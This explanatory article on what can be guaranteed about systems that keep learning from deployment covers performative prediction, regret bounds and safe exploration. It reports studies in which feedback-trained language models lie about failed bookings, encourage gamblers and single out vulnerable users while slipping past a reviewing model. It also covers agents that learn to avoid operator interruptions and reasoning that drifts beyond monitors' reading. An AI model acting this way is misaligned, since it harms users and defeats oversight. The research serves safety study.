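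One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in here, shows that the stable point can differ from the point with the lowest performative risk. There are two types of people, X = 1 and X = −1, and the model gives each person a probability of ½ + θX for some outcome. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so it changes with the prediction. Each time the company retrains on data from the previous model, the new θ is 0.2 plus a fifth of the old one. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable point, 0.25. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

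The stable model gives people of type 1 a probability of 75%, and the outcome occurs in 75% of cases. The optimal model gives them 83%, and the outcome occurs in 77%. It overstates the probability because doing so pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" therefore means best for the predictor. If the outcome is a loan default, more of the riskier customers default under the optimal model than under the stable one.

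Repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum) and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. But retraining can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

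The news service has at least two stable policies. If it shows A for long enough, nearly everyone prefers A, and showing A is then the best policy for those users. The same holds for B. In both cases the reward accurately records current preferences, which is one reason to agree with the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that performative prediction isn't just another name for Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

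*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the framework to decision processes whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. A policy is stable if it earns the highest possible return in the environment it creates. It is optimal if it earns the highest return when each policy is judged in its own environment. The paper's simplest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability θ, the rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. For instance, a might be an unfamiliar song that is pleasant only in small doses, and b might be a hit that listeners enjoy more if they don't hear it all the time.

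Whenever θ is above zero, b brings more reward than a, so a learner that follows its advantages moves towards b until it plays only b. Both songs then bring a reward of 0.5. If ε is 0.2, playing the unfamiliar song a quarter of the time would have brought 0.525 on average. The learner does not reach this better mix because its update compares the two songs at their current rewards and ignores how its own choices change those rewards.

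*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms in this field aimed only for stable policies. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly enough and the learner adds a strong enough penalty that spreads its behaviour over more states and actions. The basic model assumes the environment responds immediately to each new policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), each round's environment also depends on the previous round's environment, as users' tastes depend on their earlier tastes in the news example.

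It is hard to verify that an environment responds smoothly to changes in policy, and competitors or crowds can change course abruptly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) therefore drops the smoothness assumption and lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Such a mixture can always reach local stability, with a remaining gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Local stability means that no change of actions promises an improvement, judged by the advantages in the states that the deployed policies visit. Global stability is stricter and requires that no other policy would do better in the environments that the deployed policies create, even if it would visit other states. Mandal constructs a case in which a learner can be exactly locally stable, although for every mixture some other policy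 would do better by at least a fixed margin. A deployed learner's own records could therefore show no possible improvement even when a quite different policy would earn noticeably more.

### Incentives to change the users

So far the news service has changed its users by accident, since it shows A only because most of them already like A. Suppose users who prefer B click more eagerly, so that showing B to one of them is worth 1.1 instead of 1. On the first day, A still brings more reward, 0.55 against 0.495. If the service shows B anyway, it earns less reward for five periods and more from the sixth onward. A learner with a discount factor of zero would choose A. Once the discount factor is above about 0.85, always showing B has a higher expected return than always showing A. The learner then has an incentive to show B even while most users prefer A, because users will bring more reward after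 their tastes have changed.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake and so prevents the predicted collision. They worry about a system that gets more reward by making people easier to predict or please when its designers wanted better predictions. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would increase reward, but it stays hidden if the learning rule wouldn't respond to it.

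An obvious way to hide the incentive is to set the discount factor to zero, which makes the learner myopic. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but having cooperated on the previous step adds a full point. A myopic agent should defect every time, so an agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, which the designers meant to rule out.

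Plain policy-gradient learning almost always passed this test, but it often failed after the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Each learner was still myopic, but selection favoured those whose earlier actions had improved their later circumstances. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero failed in three of five runs even without selection, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, with a reward of −½. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

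A release gate can select for longer-term effects that the training rule ignores. For example, a company might train a recommender only on immediate clicks, run several versions for a month, and keep the one with the most engagement. That choice can favour a version that has made its users easier to please.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service, assuming that showing an article increases interest in its topic. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%. The researchers also rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment in future reward would benefit another. This mostly restored myopic behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

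### Singling out the vulnerable

Language models can tell users apart by what they write, so they can learn to influence some and leave the rest alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the feedback of simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as gambling or heavy drinking.
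- In booking conversations, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and in the simulation those who tried it had a good experience and rated the conversation higher.
- In political conversations, users were pleased when the model agreed with them.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held conversations that began from a large set of generated situations, and another language model, playing the user, rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then updated the model on these examples with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses marked good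 or bad, and repeated the procedure with the new model. The cycle imitates a company that releases a model, collects ratings and retrains.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem how to take medication from her workplace and sell it without anyone noticing. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved much worse after this training.

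At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, an assumption that is least realistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who disliked harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encouraged their harmful habits, while it gave most other users appropriate advice.

A policy can learn to give harmful encouragement to a vulnerable 2% of users even when the other 98% would rate it lower, because the update raises or lowers the probability of a response in a particular context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 3 with anyone else. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gets the highest average rating by never offering it. But suppose 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of the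 others mention some trait. About 65% of the users who mention it are then vulnerable, so encouraging them all raises the expected rating. The average rating over all users would rise by only about 0.02 points, and 97% of users would see no change. The small size of the vulnerable group slows this learning but doesn't reverse it.

The trait doesn't need to have anything to do with vulnerability. In one variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, the opening situations were identical, and the model had to work out which kind of user it was talking to during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. Removing sensitive details from user profiles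 would therefore not be enough to prevent this targeting.

The researchers tried two main remedies. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training, had little effect in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was consistently the best. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking. The reviewing model often missed this subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions explicitly said that hiding an error was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the reviewing model caught most harmful conversations, but the trained model still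 learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed.

Standard tests missed much of this because their prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Training barely changed scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored the same as before. The added safety examples made models look less harmful on the tests but didn't remove the behaviour in the therapy setting.

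Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, because these would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They also set up the scenarios to encourage harmful behaviour, with a booking tool that always failed and harmful choices that turned out well. Their results therefore show that this kind of targeting can develop, but not how often it would. Longer conversations of up to ten turns did not make the behaviour significantly worse, though training was unstable at that length.

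There is less evidence from real people, and it concerns milder effects. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading evaluators about factual and coding questions. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that ratings from real users can contribute to flattery, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether the update affected some users more than others. The benchmark gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues got from real conversations don't show whether a model would learn to manipulate real users, because a model that trains on old logs can't influence the people it learns from. None of the benchmarks tested for manipulation either, and the simulated results suggest that general tests might miss it.

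### Whose preferences count

Harmful encouragement of a gambler is easy to judge, but it is harder to say what a system should aim for when it changes what people want and they are content afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Each such recommendation scores −100 by Bob's original preferences and +100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he makes them would convert him if it looked at least three steps ahead.

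Carroll and colleagues model this by giving the person a changeable mental state θ, which determines the reward function R_θ. The system's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world. A policy may then be optimal for one mental state and bad for another. Adding θ to the state makes the mathematics work, but the model alone still doesn't determine which mental state should count.

The choice matters even for the news service. By users' first preferences, its ten periods have an average score of 0.55. By the preferences users had at the time, the average is 0.71, and by their final preferences it is 0.84. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers:

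| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people in, or make them unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still influence them |
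| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Limits the system's abilities, and clickbait can still pay |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still lead people away from it |
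| Unambiguous desirability | All sets the person might come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Counting only initial preferences can still lead the system to change someone, even though it seems the safest option because later changes of mind can't increase the system's reward. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

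No horizon is safe either. A short one rules out influencing users gradually for later reward, but it still rewards clickbait, which brings clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, but it also gives the system time to increase its reward by changing its users.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists. They note that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence is welcome, and that some products, such as tutoring systems, exist to change people. They hope only that systems can act acceptably without a complete theory, as people already do when they help each other. Operators therefore have to specify, in the requirements behind a quality measure, whose preferences count and from what time. Otherwise satisfaction can rise from year to year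 because the preferences of the people answering the survey have changed.

### Learners that set prices

A learner's environment may contain other learners. Mandal extends his result to this case and finds that several learners can all reach local stability whatever the rules of their game, though this doesn't make the outcome good for anyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program chose its price based on the latest prices and received its firm's profit as reward. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the rival made this unprofitable by cutting its own price too, and both then gradually returned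 to high prices.

The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years at one price change a day, or about a year at one a minute. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Profit margins rose after stations appeared to adopt pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests weaker competition rather than better forecasts of demand. But the researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.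 They also couldn't observe whether the programs had learned to sustain high prices, as in the simulations, or followed rules that had the same effect.

### Operators who interrupt

The people who supervise a learner are part of its environment too. If they step in whenever it does something risky, it may learn to avoid the situations in which they step in. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which learning rules don't have this problem. They treat an interruption as a temporary override in which the operator replaces the learner's chosen action with another.

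How supervision affects the support assistant depends on its learning rule. Suppose that half the users return after a question, and that answers now solve 65% of hard requests, so answering has a value of 0.3 and asking has a value of 0.405. Supervisors watch the conversations in which a user returns, and in half of them they make the assistant hand the user over to a human, with a reward of 0. Q-learning updates its estimate for asking using the best action available after the user returns, which is still to answer, so the estimate stays around 0.405. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. Half the time this is the handover, so its estimate for asking falls to about 0.2. Since this is below the 0.3 for answering, the Sarsa assistant stops asking and answers hard requests straight away, where nobody intervenes.

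Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, provided that the interruptions still let it try every action often enough. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it is modified slightly to update with the action the policy would have taken without the interruption. A basic policy-gradient learner has the same weakness as unmodified Sarsa, because it credits its earlier actions with whatever return follows, including the effects of the interruption.

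The proof covers only overrides of actions. When Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer was asking too many questions, they changed its reward, and a reward change is meant to affect what the system learns.

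## Why future behaviour is hard to bound

Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers one effect of one kind of intervention. Before letting a system learn from its users, a company would like a much broader guarantee, a limit on the harm the system could cause at any later time.

### What a useful bound would promise

Let c(π, e) be the expected harm when policy π works in environment e. For the support assistant, this could be the share of conversations that end with a wrong answer. If π_h is the policy that the learning rule produces after history h, a useful bound would promise that

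c(π_h, e) ≤ B

for every plausible history h and every environment e that the assistant might then face. B is a level of harm that the company states in advance. A weaker version would let the promise fail with some small probability.

For a frozen assistant, such a bound can be easy to find. If the assistant answers easy requests and asks about hard ones, it gives wrong answers in 4% + 1% × p of conversations, where p is the share of users who return after the assistant asks a question. This is at most 5% whatever the return rate, as long as the solution rates stay the same. A learning assistant might at some point use any of its four deterministic policies. The worst of them, answering everything, gives wrong answers in 16% of conversations, so a bound that holds whatever the assistant learns cannot be lower than 16%.

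Using the worst possible policy as the limit works when there are only four, but it is useless for a neural network, because some of its possible weights produce policies that get nearly everything wrong. A tighter limit has to rule out some of those policies. Because the learning rule chooses policies from data, this usually means ruling out the histories that lead to them, which takes strong assumptions. The company might assume that the system can recover from its mistakes, that the world changes slowly, that exploration is safe, or that the reward reflects every harm that matters.

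### Regret and the diameter

Guarantees for systems that act while they learn usually limit regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy in a chosen set. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves such a limit for UCRL2, an algorithm that learns in phases. At the start of each phase, UCRL2 picks, from all the decision processes consistent with its data, the one in which an agent could earn the most reward, and computes a nearly optimal policy for it. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, then starts the next phase. Because it assumes the most rewarding process that fits its data, UCRL2 explores actions with uncertain results until the data show that they yield less reward.

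Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the comparison is with the highest average reward that any policy could sustain in the long run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 D S √(A T log(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The limit grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

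D is the diameter, which measures how long it can take to recover from a mistake. It is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. If an annoyed customer can always be won back, but only after 20 steps on average, the diameter is at least 20. If the assistant can delete a customer's only copy of some records, no policy leads back to the earlier state, so the diameter is infinite and the formula gives no limit. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter seems necessary for interesting bounds, because a learner that tries a poor action may need up to D steps to return to a good part of the environment.

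Even with a finite diameter, the guarantee is weak. With 10 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 20 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is 6,800 × √(5T log(20T)). A learner can't lose more than 1 per step, so the limit is informative only once it falls below T, after about 5.9 billion steps. At one decision per second, that would take 187 years. Cursor Tab, with 400 million requests a day, would reach that many steps in 15 days, but it has to distinguish far more than 10 situations. With 1,000 states, the limit becomes informative after about 81 trillion steps, which would take more than 550 years at Cursor Tab's rate.

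These numbers are upper limits, and UCRL2's actual regret may be much lower. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there is some decision process in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 √(DSAT), provided there are at least 10 states and 10 actions and the diameter and T are large enough. With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, this lower bound is about 74,000 after 12 billion steps, while the upper limit for UCRL2 is still about 12 billion. The unavoidable worst-case regret therefore lies between two numbers that differ by a factor of more than 160,000. Later work has narrowed the gap. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, list a variant called UCRL2B, whose regret grows more slowly with the diameter over long periods, and an algorithm that matches the lower bound but isn't computationally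 efficient.

### What a limit on regret leaves open

Regret is a total, so it doesn't show when the losses occur or who bears them. Suppose a better theorem limited the regret to 1,000 over a million conversations, and that each badly wrong answer loses 1. The assistant could give 1,000 badly wrong answers and stay within the limit, whether they were spread evenly over the conversations, went to its first 1,000 users, or all went to users who write poor English.

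Regret also counts only losses of reward. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, encouraging a gambler's habit raised the user's rating. A policy with zero regret would encourage the habit in every user who rewards it for doing so, and a more cautious policy would have higher regret. A limit on regret therefore limits harm only if the reward subtracts enough for each harm.

An operator worried about rare disasters could replace the average with a risk measure such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes (the worst 5%, for example). But Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, point out that research on continual reinforcement learning has aimed almost exclusively at expected performance, and they argue that the two standard kinds of risk measure don't carry over. The first kind assesses risk at a fixed end date. For a system with no end date,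 this requires unlimited memory, and if the designer picks a date anyway, nothing that happens afterwards can affect the assessment. The second kind builds up the assessment step by step and requires that new observations never reverse an earlier ranking of two outcomes by risk, which Rojas and Lee consider incompatible with an agent that must keep revising its views. They propose a new class of measures that avoids both problems. Their argument depends on two axioms about what a continual learner needs, so it doesn't show that limiting rare disasters is impossible, but an operator can't simply adopt the standard measures.

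### A world that keeps changing

The limit for UCRL2 assumes that transition probabilities and rewards never change. Jaksch and colleagues extend it to a world that changes a limited number of times. If the changes divide the T steps into ℓ periods, and the learner discards its data and starts again on a suitable schedule, the regret compared with the best policy for each period is at most

65 ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S √(A log(T/δ)).

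With 10 states, 5 actions and the same diameter and confidence as before, this falls below the largest possible loss only if the periods last more than 6 quadrillion steps on average.

Theorists often use a variation budget, which limits the total size of the changes, because counting changes doesn't work well when the world changes slightly at every step. Cheung and colleagues take the largest change in average reward across all states and actions at each step, then add these up over all steps. They do the same for the transition probabilities. In the support example, the reward for answering a hard request, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.9 while the help pages are current and 0.4 while they are out of date, so each switch uses 0.5 of the budget. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) illustrates how the same budget can cover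 gradual drift or sudden shocks. The framework remains in use, for example in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Dynamic regret measures success by comparing the learner at each step with the best policy for the world at that moment. For a total budget B, Cheung and colleagues give an algorithm whose dynamic regret grows no faster than B^(1/4) T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that no learner can achieve worst-case dynamic regret below order B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

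The lower bound comes from a construction that *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sketches for a related problem. The T steps are divided into blocks of H steps, and each block starts a new problem. Within a block, one action is better by only about 1/√H, which is too little for the learner to detect reliably before the block ends, so the learner loses about √H per block, or T/√H in total. Each new block uses about 1/√H of the budget, so the T/H blocks use T/H^(3/2). Setting this equal to B gives H = (T/B)^(2/3) and a total loss of B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

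If the world never stops changing, the budget grows with time. Suppose it grows by v per step, so B = vT. The lower bound is then v^(1/3) T, which is proportional to time. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for a class of sequential optimization problems. When v is 0.001, v^(1/3) is 0.1, so the unavoidable average loss per step is of the order of 0.1. Halving that loss would require the world to change eight times more slowly.

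When regret grows in proportion to time, the average loss per step doesn't shrink to zero, but a constant loss of, say, 1% may be acceptable. The construction also uses differences that are as hard as possible to detect, whereas the switch between current and outdated help pages is large and easy to notice. Still, the operator no longer has assurance that mistakes will become rarer over time.

The theorems also rest on conditions that are hard to check in a deployed system. Cheung and colleagues assume that the diameter is finite at every moment and that the changes don't depend on the learner's behaviour. Recommendation systems that shift their users' tastes violate the second condition. Jaksch and colleagues cite a result that an opponent who chooses rewards in response to the learner's history can make the learner's losses grow in proportion to time. One version of Cheung and colleagues'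 algorithm works without knowing the budget, but an operator still needs the budget to calculate the limit. Past data may be a poor guide. Hamadanian and colleagues show that request rates from a large web company's servers can change smoothly, abruptly or with no recognizable pattern, and they found that general-purpose methods for detecting such changes performed poorly on real systems.

### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

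Suppose the support assistant gains a third action, which resets the user's account. A reset might solve nearly every hard request, or it might permanently destroy the user's records. Until the assistant tries a reset, both cases produce the same histories, so a learning rule can't treat them differently. A rule that eventually tries a reset causes permanent harm in the second case, while a rule that never tries one gives up reward forever in the first. No rule can avoid both outcomes unless it starts with some information about resets or can get it without trying one.

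*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general theorem of this kind. The theorem covers all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that change and ones where mistakes can't be undone. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the expected return of its policy approaches, with probability 1, the best possible return from its current position. This is a modest standard, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it if it does as well as possible from there.

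The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, with nearly perfect rewards from then on. Under these two conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable sequence of decisions would cause the event within a set number of steps, with more than some minimum probability.

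The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every course of action forever. Suppose it stopped trying one after 50 attempts. There is a computable environment that matches the true one up to that point but gives perfect rewards forever after a 51st attempt. The agent can't tell the two apart and has to become optimal in both, so it can't stop at 50 or any other number. If each attempt has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. A similar result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

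The title comes from applying the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed. If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability. They accept that this word wouldn't suit a chess program. It wouldn't suit the support assistant either, because if the company withdraws the assistant's permission to reset accounts, the harmful event becomes inaccessible and the assistant loses only one tool.

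The theorem implies that a designer can't guarantee both that a system will eventually do as well as possible in any computable world and that it will avoid a disaster that stays within its reach. This doesn't mean that deployed learners will cause disasters, because common learning rules don't meet the theorem's standard of optimality. For instance, Cohen and colleagues note that ε-greedy exploration can miss patterns that appear only at increasingly rare moments.

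Prior knowledge can let an agent stop exploring, but the agent is then no longer guaranteed to become optimal eventually. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, the probability that it will never earn 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Stopping is reasonable, but if the action starts to earn 1 at step 1,000, the agent never finds out.

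Another approach is to leave exploration to a mentor who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee, which hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. In a simulated grid where about a fifth of the squares were permanent traps, the mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than either the mentor or three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

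Mentee's guarantee covers reward and doesn't rule out harm. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may still enter a trap while using what it has learned, if it generalizes badly from its experience. The mentor also has to be trustworthy in the situations that matter. For example, support staff could show the assistant which accounts are safe to reset only if they knew which ones were safe.

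### What the reward does not measure

Even where exploration is safe, the reward may leave important behaviour unconstrained. One example is the reasoning that language models write before they answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends only on whether a program finds the final answer correct. Developers want the reasoning to stay readable, because people and monitoring software use it to work out what a model intends to do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, preprint, October 2026) proves that this kind of training lets the language drift without limit and that capping the drift also caps the reward.

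They measure drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's output. If P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a question x, and π is the model's distribution, then

LD(π) = E[KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))].

Sullivan and Koller represent training as any sequence of policies in which the expected reward never falls. To show that drift can be unlimited, they define a policy that answers each question with the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Mixing more and more of this policy into the original one never lowers the expected reward, but the drift grows without limit. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to match given examples of reasoning as well as answers, and they prove that the drift then has a finite limit.

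Sullivan and Koller note that the proof shows what the reward permits, not what a training algorithm is likely to do. They also cite the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original policy. But an operator can't get a bound from the reward, because policies with unreadable reasoning can earn as much reward as policies with clear reasoning.

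The claim that limiting drift lowers the achievable reward needs more caution. Sullivan and Koller prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. They assume that people have a nonzero probability of giving every possible answer, including wrong ones. A policy with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer, so its KL divergence is infinite even if its reasoning is perfectly clear.

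This may matter little. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning but makes fewer mistakes at the end. Its drift is 0.14 when it is wrong 1% of the time, 0.37 at 0.1%, and about 1.06 at one mistake in a million. A cap of 0.37 would therefore lower this model's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steep the trade-off is in practice.

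They expect it to matter more on problems that people struggle with. If people mostly reason wrongly about a problem and a model keeps reasoning as they do, it can give right answers only by attaching them to wrong reasoning, so its words no longer mean what they seem to. But the model could instead favour the rare correct reasoning that people produce. If people are right 1% of the time and the model raises this to 99%, its drift is about 4.5 even though every line may be readable, because the measure counts any change from how often people write something.

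The experiments give some support to the concern about readability. Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning separately, with five random seeds for each. They then gave other language models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the predictions were worse after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions of similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. This hypothesis is plausible but not established, because they tested only three small models on one dataset.

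Engineers can limit drift directly, for example by restricting how far updates move the policy, but they may have to accept some loss of reward. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models provides indirect evidence of this trade-off. A penalty for mixing languages made the models' reasoning more readable but reduced performance, though this didn't directly test whether capping drift lowers reward.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

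Engineers could object that these theorems matter little for ordinary products. Lyft's matching system has learned continuously since 2021, and the published results are good. When it makes a bad match, a driver loses some income or a rider loses some time, and the system can do better in the next round.

Worst-case formulas are a poor forecast of typical performance. Jaksch and colleagues prove that expected regret grows only with the logarithm of time if the best policy is clearly better than the next best, but the constants in that bound are large. With 10 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 20 and a gap of 0.1 in average reward between the two policies, the bound's main term alone exceeds the largest possible loss for the first 57 billion steps.

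But Lyft's case shows why the assumptions matter. Most matching mistakes are recoverable, the system can only pair drivers with riders, and the company measures cancellations and ratings as well as the reward. A programming assistant that can delete files can take some actions that nobody can undo. The same learning rule could be acceptable at Lyft but dangerous in the assistant, and a good average record at Lyft wouldn't rule out that danger.

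A policy's good record is evidence only about the feedback histories that have occurred. A long record makes a high failure rate unlikely if failures are independent, but failures caused by malicious users are not, because these users can look for the feedback that does the most damage. A product open to the public could therefore plausibly receive a sequence of feedback that would be very unlikely by chance.

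### Frozen policies in a changing world

Frozen policies lack general bounds too. The 5% limit on the frozen support assistant's wrong answers holds only while the solution rates stay the same. If a product redesign reduced the solution rate for easy requests from 95% to 40%, the assistant would give wrong answers in 48% to 60% of conversations, depending on how many users return. A learner with enough exploration would learn to ask a question every time, because answering would then have a value of −0.2 for both types of request. This would nearly eliminate wrong answers but also leave every request unsolved.

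Bounding a frozen policy's behaviour takes fewer assumptions than bounding a learner's, because the company only has to consider how one policy behaves in different environments. For a learner, it also has to consider which policy the learning rule would produce after each possible history. Being easier to analyse doesn't make a frozen policy less harmful. If the environment keeps changing, its regret can also grow in proportion to time, and faster than a learner's. In the simulation by Hamadanian and colleagues, a pre-trained agent performed poorly on a workload very different from those it had trained on.

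## What can be guaranteed

No general bound covers everything a learning system might do, but operators can restrict how far each update moves the policy, how much evidence an update needs and which actions the system may take. They can also keep old checkpoints in case something goes wrong. These measures support narrower guarantees, under assumptions that a deployed system may not satisfy.

### Limits on a single update

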